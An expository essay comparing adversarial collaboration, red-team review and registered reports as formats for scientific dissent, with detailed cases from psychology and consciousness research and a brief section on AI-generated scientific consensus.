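# Adversarial Collaboration, Red-Team Review and Registered Reports as Formats for Scientific Dissent

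## What structured dissent is, and which format fits which dispute

Structured dissent is disagreement under rules set in advance. The rules settle who takes part, what they test, who decides and what they publish. Science has three main formats for it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results design a study together. In a red-team review, critics agree, usually for pay, to look for errors in a study. A registered report is an article that a journal accepts based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. People who promote these formats are mostly responding to problems they see in how scientists argue without them.

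### How scientists ordinarily disagree

Before a study is published, most of the arguing about it happens in peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who write criticisms and recommend accepting or rejecting it. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) reports that reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree, that they often miss major errors, and that those with the right expertise often lack the time or incentive to look closely.

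After a study is published, a critic can send the journal a comment. The original authors answer in a reply, and the critic's response to that reply is called a rejoinder. BMC Agriculture, for example, prefers comments under 1,200 words, according to its *Matters Arising* page. The editors send the comment to the original authors for a formal response, and may then send both texts to referees. The comment must rest on what was known when the original paper came out, not on later findings.

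Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined 330 leading journals and found that 207 accepted critiques of published papers. Journals that set limits typically allowed 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words. Of 2,066 research articles from 2018 in the journals that accepted critiques, 39 had critiques linked to them, 58 in total. The authors replied to 44 of these critiques, and in 41 of the replies they asserted that their core claims stood. Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction.

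Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge whether the replies were justified, and some of the 41 may well have been right. More than half of the critiques came from clinical medicine, which has the tightest limits on length and time. But 51 of the 58 critiques contained no new data or analysis, and hardly any of the replies did either. So the typical exchange consisted of two short arguments about a paper, with nothing in either that could have forced anyone to change their mind.

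The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, had reached a similar view from his own disputes. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he called the usual way of conducting controversies "angry science". Critics caricature the other side's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature, and announce that the whole position has collapsed. Hardly anyone concedes anything. By Kahneman's count, Gerd Gigerenzer had spent thirty-seven years criticizing the work Kahneman did with Amos Tversky. Kahneman also thought such disputes made him a worse scientist, because he lost his objectivity once he started scoring points. In *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, an interview published by the Association for Psychological Science, he compared the onlookers to people keeping score at a boxing match and said that very little gets learned.

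Lee Jussim, a psychologist who wrote up an exchange with Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*, likes the remedy but strongly disagrees with the complaint that published criticism is wasted effort, because new studies cannot expose every mistake. His example is a review of research on conservatives that counted Stalin and Castro as conservatives because they tried to hold on to power once they had it. An experiment cannot show that this is a bad use of the word, so someone has to explain why in writing. Jussim seems right about this, so the formats suit disputes that evidence could shift and cannot replace published criticism in the others.

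Even civil opponents can publish for years without their findings converging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) gives the example of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to steer behaviour. One group estimated a small to medium effect, while another analysed the same data under different assumptions and found none. Other conflicts are illusory, because the two sides use one word for different things without checking. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) attributes the persistence of such standoffs to a system that rewards novelty, protects fiefdoms and gives researchers little reason to publish null results or repeat old studies.

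### The three formats

**Adversarial collaboration** is a joint study designed by researchers, called adversaries, who expect different results. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps disagreeing scholars set up such studies, describes three commitments. Each side states the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. Together they design a test that both consider fair and agree beforehand could change their minds. Then they publish jointly, whatever the result. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published an early protocol and offered it as a better way to argue than replies and rejoinders. They still disagreed at the end, but they had not made agreement the measure of success.

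Many of these projects have an arbiter (or moderator), a third party whom both sides accept. The arbiter settles disputes over procedure and may run the study. Whether a project needs one depends partly on how well the adversaries get on. Kahneman told Big Think that friends can often manage without one and write up the result in two voices, while adversaries with tenser relations may need an arbiter to run the experiment.

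Pinning adversaries down in advance matters because a theory rarely predicts anything observable by itself. A researcher has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as that the questionnaire measures the right feeling or that the instrument is sensitive enough, and if the prediction fails, the researcher can blame one of those and keep the theory. Kahneman, for example, had claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. When Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec reported that old people spend far more time regretting what they had not done, Kahneman replied that this regret is wistful, not the intense kind he had meant. That may be a good answer, but it depends on denying that time spent on a regret shows how much it stings, an assumption nobody had written down before the finding came out. Kahneman called such an added qualification an "extra wrinkle"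 and observed that people find it hard to think of one before a result and easy afterwards.

In a **red-team review**, an organiser recruits critics, and usually pays them, to find errors in a study. The name comes from the military. LaPlume explains in *Red Teams* that a red team attacks something and a blue team defends it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in *Nature* for bringing such critics into each phase of a research project. He told Cursor, the news site of his university in Eindhoven, that the idea was modelled on the software industry, where hackers earn money by exposing bugs.

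Red-team review changes more about peer review than whether critics are paid. In the trial that Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, critics received the materials, data and code and were asked to look for errors in any part of the project, not only the write-up. Each critical error they found earned a donation to charity. A neutral arbiter read the critics' reports and the authors' answers and decided which errors were critical, which is a different job from running an experiment between two camps. Lakens and Tiokhin say that critics should ideally join at the start, while the authors can still fix the design. The format also works after publication. The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme pays investigators to find errors in published papers, and pays more for more serious errors.

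A **registered report** is an article whose question and methods a journal reviews and accepts before the results are known. The authors submit their hypotheses, procedure and planned analyses, and reviewers can demand changes while they are still easy to make. If the plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the approved plan. After the authors have collected the data, reviewers read the manuscript again, but check only that the authors kept to the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions.

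People often confuse registered reports with preregistration, which is a dated public record of predictions and analyses made before the data are seen. A preregistration lets readers tell a prediction from a pattern that the researchers noticed later. It carries no promise from any journal, though, and nobody need have reviewed the plan. A team can preregister a badly designed study, or preregister a good one, dislike what comes out and leave it in a drawer. (Readers might at least notice the gap, if they go looking for it.)

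| | Adversarial collaboration | Red-team review | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | From the design of the study to the joint article | At any phase, including after publication | Before data collection, with a check at the end |
| Who disagrees | Researchers with opposed predictions | Recruited critics and the study's authors | Reviewers and authors, over the plan |
| Who decides | The adversaries together, or an arbiter where they cannot agree | An arbiter, on how serious each error is | The journal's editors, on reviewers' advice |
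| What the parties promise beforehand | To treat the test as fair and publish jointly | To pay the critics and open the files to them | To publish whatever the result, if the authors follow the plan |
| Fault it can best expose | A wrong theory | A faulty analysis | A result that would otherwise have been suppressed |

### Matching the format to the dispute

Adversarial collaboration is the natural choice when two camps make opposed predictions about something they could both observe. In such disputes, each camp may run experiments that favor its own view, often without knowing it. Kahneman thought this bias entered at the design stage, when researchers use their intuition to pick experiments likely to support them. An adversary pushes for experiments that might count against their view. Isch and colleagues credit preregistration and data sharing with real gains in transparency, but these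 practices don't replace an adversary. A team whose members all share one view can still openly preregister a measure that its opponents would never have accepted.

Adversarial collaboration is also the hardest format to arrange, because it needs two willing sides. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has done a couple, told Jussim that these projects work best between people who like each other and are curious whether they are right. In the fields with the worst feuds, scholars have often worked hard to destroy one another, and Ferguson calls it fantasy to expect them to spend years on a joint project.

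A red-team review fits a doubt about one particular paper, such as whether the code has a bug or the sample differs from its description. Critics can check for such errors without holding a rival theory, and may not care whether the hypothesis is true. But a paper can pass the review with no errors found and still support a false theory if everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption.

A registered report suits a test that nobody has run yet and that could produce an unwelcome result, such as one that is dull or that would embarrass a sponsor or the authors. The journal promises to publish the study before the results are known. Adversarial collaboration and red-team review don't help if the study never appears. A registered report can't help with results that researchers have already buried, unless someone runs the same study again.

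Many disputes have more than one of these problems, and people do combine the formats. A paper by Jussim, Clark and others argues that adversarial collaborations and registered reports make up for each other's weaknesses. The adversaries make sure that the registered plan is a fair test, and the plan stops them from quibbling afterwards about what they predicted. The Templeton Foundation has funded large tests of rival theories of consciousness that add another safeguard by having neutral laboratories collect the data.

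*Not quite adversarial collaboration* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog about a proposed replication, agrees that preregistration leaves some problems untouched and that expert outsiders can help with them. But it sees no advantage in calling the outsiders adversaries, since they are useful because they aren't already committed to the result. That argument is persuasive for checking one doubtful finding, but less so when two theories compete, because a rival usually knows which experiment a theory's defenders would most like to avoid, and a neutral outsider may not.

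### When an AI system produced the conclusion

All of this assumes that people reached the disputed conclusion and that other people doubt it. Neither is necessarily true of an AI-produced consensus, meaning a conclusion widely accepted mainly because AI systems derived it, synthesised it or agree on it.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is a current example of a system that could feed into one of these formats. It uses several AI agents based on Google's Gemini model. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another criticises them as a "virtual peer reviewer". A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs through simulated scientific debates and scoring them with the Elo rating system used in chess. Further agents refine and combine the leading ideas, and the scientist receives a final research proposal. Google has built a tool for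 individual researchers on top of Co-Scientist, called Hypothesis Generation in its *Gemini for Science* announcement.

A hypothesis at the top of that ranking is still only a proposal, and Google DeepMind presents the system as a partner for scientists, who remain responsible for how they use its output. The hypothesis would become an AI-produced consensus if researchers accepted it mainly because the system had ranked it first, or because several such systems gave the same answer. It would have gone through reviews and debates that resemble dissent, but the same underlying model would have supplied every side, and there might be no rival camp of researchers who had worked out the opposite view and had reason to defend it.

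A challenger is a person or AI system that formally contests an accepted conclusion. The question is whether a challenger could use adversarial collaboration, red-team review or a registered report to contest a conclusion that AI systems produced and most researchers accept, and who would then serve as adversary, critic and arbiter.

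## Designing an experiment with an opponent: adversarial collaboration in psychology

Adversarial collaboration has caught on mainly in psychology. According to McQueen and Müller's *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), the first explicit case appears to be a 1988 paper by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Latham's and Erez's teams had run separate experiments on the effect of letting people help set their own goals. Their results differed markedly, so the opponents designed experiments together to settle the disagreement.

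Kahneman did not know of that paper when he drew up his own procedure. He had seen the need for one decades earlier, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were both studying. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and the result favored hers. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", by which he meant that people become cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain. Neither of them changed their mind, and it took eight more years to publish the experiments.

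So agreement between two people that a test is fair isn't enough. Several of the rules Kahneman later worked out make most sense as defences against people explaining away results that contradict their predictions.

### Stating the disagreement

In 2001, Mellers and colleagues published eight recommendations for adversarial collaboration, after trying an earlier version of the protocol on a dispute about the Linda problem. In the original problem, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised, people read that Linda, a fictional woman, is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she cared about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

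Psychologists call this error the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds much more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

By the 1990s the argument had moved to a version in which participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators, among them Ralph Hertwig, held that using frequencies can reduce such errors or even eliminate them. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky found that the effect mostly disappeared when the same participants estimated both categories, which makes it easy to notice that one contains the other. But when one group estimated "bank tellers" and a separate group estimated "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group still gave higher estimates.

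Hertwig thought the word "and" was ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either, not only the colleagues who are also friends. If participants understood "bank tellers and active feminists" that way, their higher estimates were not a mistake. In Munich, he gave groups of 30 students different wordings and asked how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit the description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers, 337 for the "and" wording, and 125 for bank tellers "who are" active in the feminist movement. Of the students who saw the "and" wording, 30% asked, without prompting, which sense he meant.

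A broad dispute about human rationality had now narrowed to a question the two sides could test, which was how people read the word "and". Kahneman conceded that the word can be ambiguous, but he did not believe that the participants had taken it to mean "either".

Opponents often have to talk at length before they get this far. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), in *How do scientific views change?*, describe a long collaboration on working memory, the small amount of information that a person keeps in mind while using it. They advise opponents to define their terms and to work out what the other side means, which may not be what it literally says. One collaborator, Robert Logie, had proposed retiring the "central executive", a supposed control system in the mind. His opponents might have thought he was denying that mental effort exists, but some of them had heard him use the phrase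 "mental effort" in a public lecture. In the end they weren't sure that they disagreed with him about it. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, suspects that some of the field's theories are compatible because they address different levels of explanation. Where that is so, opponents don't need an experiment to decide between them.

### Choosing the adversaries and the arbiter

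Mellers and colleagues recommend considering an arbiter when the theoretical differences are deep or the two laboratories work in very different ways. In their protocol, the arbiter also collects the data. Kahneman and Hertwig needed an arbiter, and Barbara Mellers, whom they both trusted, took the role. By Kahneman's account, he and Hertwig both really wanted to win, they didn't entirely trust each other, and the project was sometimes quite unpleasant.

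Three arbiters described their work to Isch and colleagues, who surveyed people with experience of adversarial collaborations. The arbiters paused meetings when people got angry, sometimes moved the two sides into separate email threads, and chased busy people about deadlines. One avoided learning which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results, so that she couldn't favour a side. The working-memory project had no outside arbiter, but its postdoctoral fellows, who were less committed to any theory than the senior researchers, helped to break deadlocks.

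The people surveyed advise choosing an adversary who is curious, respectful and humble. This should help a project to finish, but an agreeable opponent may accept a test that the theory's fiercest defenders would have rejected, and those defenders can then ignore the result. When a theory's main proponents refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting more peripheral supporters, which carries the same risk. They also report an argument for including both senior researchers, who have a stake in seeing their theory treated fairly, and junior ones, who find it easier to compromise and are well placed to analyse the data.

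### Agreeing on measures and predictions

For the joint study, Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He thought hardly anyone would read it as "either" and predicted that it would remove the conjunction effect. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the effect would survive. He added "feminist bank tellers", which contains no conjunction, and predicted an effect there too. They agreed that "who are" would produce no effect, since Kahneman thought people would take it as practically an instruction to count only the women who were both. Each man had accepted the other's phrases beforehand, so neither could later complain that his opponent had rigged the wording.

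Mellers and colleagues recommend that each side look for results that would change its mind "at least to some extent", and say in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes all this down so that the parties don't later argue about what they remember predicting. This part of the protocol reflects Kahneman and Hertwig's arguments about exactly what they had committed themselves to. If the dispute involves unpublished data, the opponents should also repeat that work in their initial study, as the first joint experiment did when it retested the wordings from Hertwig's unpublished Munich work.

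In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, Diehl, Revers and colleagues (2025) asked university students whether a university should cancel various fictional talks. Two of the researchers expected students to discriminate against conservative views. Their two critics expected no such difference and thought students would object to opinion presented in place of research, and to talks that might harm vulnerable groups. A fifth researcher acted as referee. In the first experiment, a conservative viewpoint raised support for cancelling a talk by 31 percentage points. Presenting a journalist's opinion instead of a professor's research raised it by 7 points, as did adding a policy recommendation. Criticism from campus groups made no difference. Because the researchers wrote down their predictions, readers can see that the critics were right that academic standards matter to students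 but wrong about the effect of conservative views, which was the largest in the study.

Cowan and colleagues required every camp to predict every result, often in a hurry, and found afterwards that they couldn't always tell which predictions followed from a theory and which somebody had made just to fill a gap. If a prediction made to fill a gap fails, that is little evidence against the theory. Recording how strongly each side holds each prediction would help, and some researchers now want to set numerical values for how much a given result should change each side's mind.

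### Holding the data and running the study

Under the 2001 protocol, the arbiter controls the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side and report what happened. Without this rule, either side could block an unwelcome result by withdrawing. The working-memory researchers used a different safeguard, running each study in two laboratories at once so that no single camp produced the evidence.

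Under the protocol, both sides also agree in advance to treat the first study as inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment. Kahneman regarded this as the key provision. It gives someone who has just thought of a clever reason to dismiss the result a chance to test it. The protocol also sets deadlines, because delay leads to discord.

Mellers collected the data for three experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a single description, so nobody compared "bank tellers" directly with "bank tellers and feminists". Participants also saw a second story, about a man called James. In the first experiment they also estimated one unrelated filler category for Linda, the number of high school teachers. The conjunction effect appeared with "and", "and are" and "feminist bank tellers", as Kahneman had predicted. It also appeared with "bank tellers who are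 feminists", which neither man had expected. The James story produced no effect with any wording.

The researchers suspected that the filler categories had influenced the results, and Hertwig proposed an experiment without any. For the next experiment, Kahneman asked for five fillers and for participants to rank all the categories before estimating them.

| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, with ranking |
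|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 (effect) | 30.4 (effect) | 26.4 (effect) |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 (effect) | 21.8 | 22.8 (effect) |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 (effect) | 23.1 | not tested |

Without fillers, the effect disappeared for "and are" and "who are" but remained for "and", as Hertwig had originally predicted. With five fillers, it returned for "and are". Mellers and colleagues call this pattern their most striking finding, which none of them had anticipated.

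### One article, two interpretations

The protocol commits everyone to a joint article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns the editors that demands for major revisions could make the project unworkable.

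In their separate discussions, Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that a filler category makes people compare items, and that comparing makes the conjunction effect more likely. Kahneman argued that comparison encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, whereas people read a single item more carefully and notice what "and are" implies. He considered Hertwig's explanation refuted, because with fillers the clear wording gave the same results as the ambiguous one.

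Hertwig granted that ambiguity had mattered less in the experiments with fillers, but he still thought it explained the experiment without them. He also pointed out that between the experiment with no fillers and the one with five, the estimate for "and are" barely rose, from 21.8 to 22.8, while the estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3. Perhaps the fillers had only lowered the figure used for comparison and hadn't made anyone overestimate feminist bank tellers. If so, a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

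This is a good point, but the experiment with one filler doesn't fit it well. In that experiment, the estimate for "and are" was 40.2, nearly double the figure without fillers, while the estimate for bank tellers was only about three points higher. So each man could cite a pair of experiments that supported his view. These comparisons are loose, because the five-filler experiment used students at a different university and only about 40 people per group.

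Most readers would probably have missed this if the authors had agreed on a bland joint paragraph. Separate discussions also tend to produce new predictions. Kahneman, for example, proposed repeating the experiment without fillers while participants were mildly distracted, which should bring the errors back if his account is right.

In an earlier project, in the 1990s, the editor of *Psychological Science* offered to publish a joint study by Nelson Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman. When they couldn't agree on what the results meant, the editor suggested splitting the discussion. Cowan thought there was too little space for that, so they compromised on the text instead. Cowan and colleagues admit that the reward of a prestigious publication made the compromise easier.

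### Reconciling two findings on income and happiness

Adversaries don't always need a new experiment. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported, from more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans, that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, and each doubling of income was associated with the same gain.

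Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, started by assuming that both findings were valid. They guessed that the levelling off might occur only among unhappy people, and tested this on Killingsworth's data with quantile regression. Ordinary regression tracks average happiness, while quantile regression tracks a chosen point in the distribution, such as the level that the least happy 15% fall below. They adjusted the old threshold for inflation to $100,000 and compared the slopes below and above it.

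At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people it became steeper above $100,000, which nobody had expected. The bends at the two ends of the happiness distribution roughly cancelled out, which helped produce Killingsworth's straight line.

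They also worked out where each side had gone wrong. The Gallup survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happiness during much of the previous day. Among people with high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum. Such questions can identify unhappy people but can't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a test that most elderly patients pass easily, which measures dementia and not intelligence. Killingsworth had looked only at averages. All these differences are small, as the median happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale.

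This is probably the most attractive example of the format, since it explains both findings and both mistakes. But the article's subtitle prematurely calls the conflict "resolved". Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the collaborators never estimated where the threshold lay. They took it from the 2010 study, split the data there and fitted separate lines to the two halves. This method allows happiness to jump suddenly at $100,000, and among the least happy 15% the fitted lines do jump, which makes no sense under the collaborators' explanation. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a line with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If the curve for unhappy people flattened at all, it did so only above $200,000, where there is little data. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also puts the plateau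 at around $200,000.

The collaboration had departed from the 2001 protocol because Killingsworth, one of the adversaries, analysed the data himself, while Mellers acted as facilitator. Deaton took no part, and a note on the article warns readers not to assume that he endorses it. There is no evidence that anyone behaved badly, but once both adversaries had an account in which each had been partly right, neither had much reason to challenge the threshold on which it rested, and the challenge came from an outsider.

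### Collaborations that last for years

Cowan and colleagues think one article is usually not enough to test a broad theory. Their project brought together three laboratories, each with a different theory of working memory. In the multicomponent theory, separate mental systems store and process information. In the time-based resource-sharing theory, memories decay unless people rehearse them or use attention to refresh them. In the embedded-processes theory, people keep a few items in a limited focus of attention.

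The researchers had participants memorise a string of letters, do simple sums for ten seconds and then recall the letters. They first adjusted the difficulty of each task so that each participant got about 80% right. Only the multicomponent theory required this adjustment, but all three camps came to regard it as an improvement. The multicomponent theory predicts that people will then do both tasks together as well as they do each alone, while the other two theories predict that they will do worse.

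*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported four such experiments. People did the sums about as well while remembering letters as they did otherwise, which fits the multicomponent theory, but they remembered fewer letters when they also did the sums, which fits its rivals. In a later study of people aged 18 to 81, doing both tasks at once reduced performance more as age increased, as only the embedded-processes camp had predicted. Younger and older people were equally good at giving one task priority, which that camp had not predicted.

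The results challenged parts of all three theories, but none of the senior researchers gave theirs up. Cowan and colleagues argue that the theories will still converge, because all must now account for the same data, including results that a camp working alone might have preferred to ignore. The theories may have been fairly close already. In the review *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, supporters of that model judge that most rival theories differ from it largely in detail and emphasis.

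Whether this convergence is progress depends on how the theories change. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished theories that absorb surprises and remain useful from those that survive only by adding awkward exceptions. Kahneman believed that everyone, except perhaps the theorist, can eventually tell which kind a theory is. He therefore thought adversarial collaboration could advance a field without converting the adversaries. He may have been too hopeful about how soon this happens. After almost 50 years of experiments on working memory, psychologists had not agreed on how to define it or which theory of it was best.

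### What the participants report

In the main survey of people who have tried adversarial collaboration, Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects and received responses from 29, representing 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar size. Most also rated the result as better than their other work, and nobody rated it as worse. Respondents most often reported no personal conflict. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although 9 of them would want the right partner or question first.

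About 34% said that the collaboration had changed beliefs, their own or their adversary's, 24% said that it had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of this last group said that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Perhaps none of these projects had a loser, or the losers didn't answer. But this also looks very much like the 15 IQ points that people seem to gain when they explain away unwelcome results, even among people who had signed up for a fair test.

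A more basic limitation is that everyone who responded came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it. Isch and colleagues found one abandoned collaboration, and nobody who had started a project without finishing it replied to them. So the survey can't show how often these projects collapse, or how much conflict there is in those that do. It also can't show that the format improves research, because the participants rated their own work, there was no comparison group, and people who can finish a project with an opponent may do better work than average anyway. The researchers asked participants whether their beliefs had changed, but hadn't measured those beliefs before the projects began.

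The participants' testimony about experimental design is more persuasive, because they had nothing to gain from it. One admitted to becoming more sceptical of the literature after realising how many experiments are set up in ways that favour the argument the researchers want to make. The arbiters had watched both teams state the choices they would have made on their own, and could see how each team would have reached a confident conclusion that contradicted the other's.

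### How collaborations fail

Many proposed adversarial collaborations never start. Kahneman once proposed a joint study to two former friends who had attacked a paper of his, but they declined. One said that a controversy would be more interesting. He later urged researchers on behavioural priming to replicate one another's favourite results. (In the best-known priming study, people who had been made to think of old age walked more slowly.) Essentially no one agreed, and he concluded that they weren't sure their findings would replicate. Isch and colleagues worry more generally that people who doubt their own theory may be the most reluctant to test it with an opponent, in which case the format will tend to miss the theories that most need it.

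Even willing adversaries may face pressure from their own side. When Kahneman began working with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for admiring expert intuition, people in both camps objected. Cowan and colleagues add that some disputes, such as the one over recovered memories of childhood abuse, may be too emotional for the two sides to work together.

Once a project is under way, the need for agreement can weaken the test, because each side can block a design and may well block the one it thinks most threatens its theory. Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that a single group working alone might have designed a bolder experiment and argued more boldly for its theory. The protocol's rule that each side gets a further experiment partly remedies this, because a test rejected as too one-sided in the first round can be proposed again in the next.

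Agreement can also blunt the conclusions. Cowan and colleagues say that they reached the verdict that no current theory was adequate by consensus, so that they could agree on a discussion section. They suspect that any one group would have slanted the same data towards its own theory. Still, a verdict that both sides were partly right isn't suspicious in itself. Kahneman's three joint experiments all ended messily, with wrong predictions on both sides, and he came to see this as likely and even desirable, because each side had pushed for experiments that would embarrass the other. The income study's verdict deserves more suspicion than the Linda study's, where the wrong predictions are plain to see, because it reconciled the two sides using a threshold they had assumed rather than estimated.

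Finally, some adversaries give up. In the abandoned project that Isch and colleagues found, the two sides published separate papers. Others go back on what they agreed. The theorists in the large collaborations on consciousness promised to take unwelcome results seriously, but Kahneman predicted that they would break that promise in good faith.

### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Kahneman and Klein spent six or seven years working out when to trust expert intuition, without running an experiment. They agreed on three conditions, but Klein remained an admirer of experts and Kahneman a critic. In July 2026 McQueen and Müller, a philosopher and a physicist, published a template for collaborations of this kind. They had found no journal article in philosophy that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute.

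Their template has an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic. It runs in five steps:

1. The two identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would shift their views.
2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects misunderstandings.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to the theory as stated.
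4. The advocate answers, using only ideas already in the published theory. They repeat this exchange of objections and answers as often as they need to.
5. They stop when one of them concedes something. Either the critic concedes that the theory can meet an objection without revision, though only through a new and non-obvious argument, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising or adding to.

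An optional mediator settles disputes over procedure. The final step replaces an experimental result and doesn't require the advocate or the critic to change their mind about the theory.

McQueen and Müller based the template on two projects in which they swapped roles. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. With a mediator, they built a minimal example and found that the proposal's equations needed surprisingly many extra terms. In the other, Müller defended his own theory, algorithmic idealism, against McQueen's objections.

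Having the critic defend the theory first seems the most useful part, and opponents planning an ordinary experiment could borrow it. The condition for success is more doubtful, because the two parties decide for themselves whether an argument is new and non-obvious, and both want a paper. Under the template, if the advocate easily answers every objection, the two parties have nothing worth publishing. A theory's success against a competent critic would then go unpublished, as null results from experiments often do.

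## Testing two theories of consciousness: integrated information against global workspace

Several theories of consciousness make claims about the brain that researchers can test, even though nobody can observe another person's experience. Between 2018 and 2025, the Cogitate Consortium ran an adversarial collaboration on two of the most prominent, integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT).

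Researchers have been collecting brain data on consciousness for three decades, yet more than 20 theories still have serious support, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*. Part of the reason may be how they design experiments. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student of the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik, surveyed more than 400 published experiments and found that he could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone. Kahneman had suspected that bias enters at the design stage, and Yaron's survey suggests that this happened throughout consciousness research.

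### What the two theories claim

GNWT grew out of an idea that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Some early artificial intelligence systems had a "blackboard" on which independent programs shared information, and Baars thought the mind had something similar. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the idea into a theory of the brain. On this theory, specialised circuits unconsciously process a lot of information at once. A small part of it gets through a bottleneck into the "workspace", a network of neurons with long-range connections, which broadcasts it to the rest of the brain for use in decisions and learning. Being conscious of a face means having information about it broadcast in this way.

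*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) explains that information enters the workspace suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Activity crosses a threshold and spreads through the network, an event the theory's supporters call ignition. The network includes parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, but the theory gives a leading role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

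IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, began with five properties that he takes every experience to have: it exists for the person who has it, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified, and it has definite borders. He then asked what a physical system would need to have the same properties. His answer was that its parts must affect one another in a way that is lost if they are considered separately. A quantity called phi measures how much of the system's causal power is irreducible to that of its parts. IIT identifies an experience with the whole structure of causes and effects within the system that has the most phi.

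None of this refers to the brain, so IIT's supporters need further assumptions to apply the theory to it. They argue that dense, gridlike networks should have high phi, and that the cortex towards the back of the brain is wired like this. They therefore expect consciousness to reside mainly in a posterior "hot zone" covering the parietal and occipital lobes and part of the temporal lobes. They can't confirm this by calculation, because nobody can yet compute phi for anything as complex as a human brain. Melloni and colleagues, who include Tononi and Dehaene, call the claim about location an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT.

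### From theories to predictions

In March 2018 Dawid Potgieter of the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, hosted a weekend workshop in Seattle for 14 people. Dehaene, Tononi and Hakwan Lau attended. Lau advocates higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself. The group never found predictions that differed enough to separate these theories from GNWT, so it left higher-order theories for another collaboration. Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, who all had a record of challenging theories of consciousness, agreed to lead the project, and Kahneman advised them.

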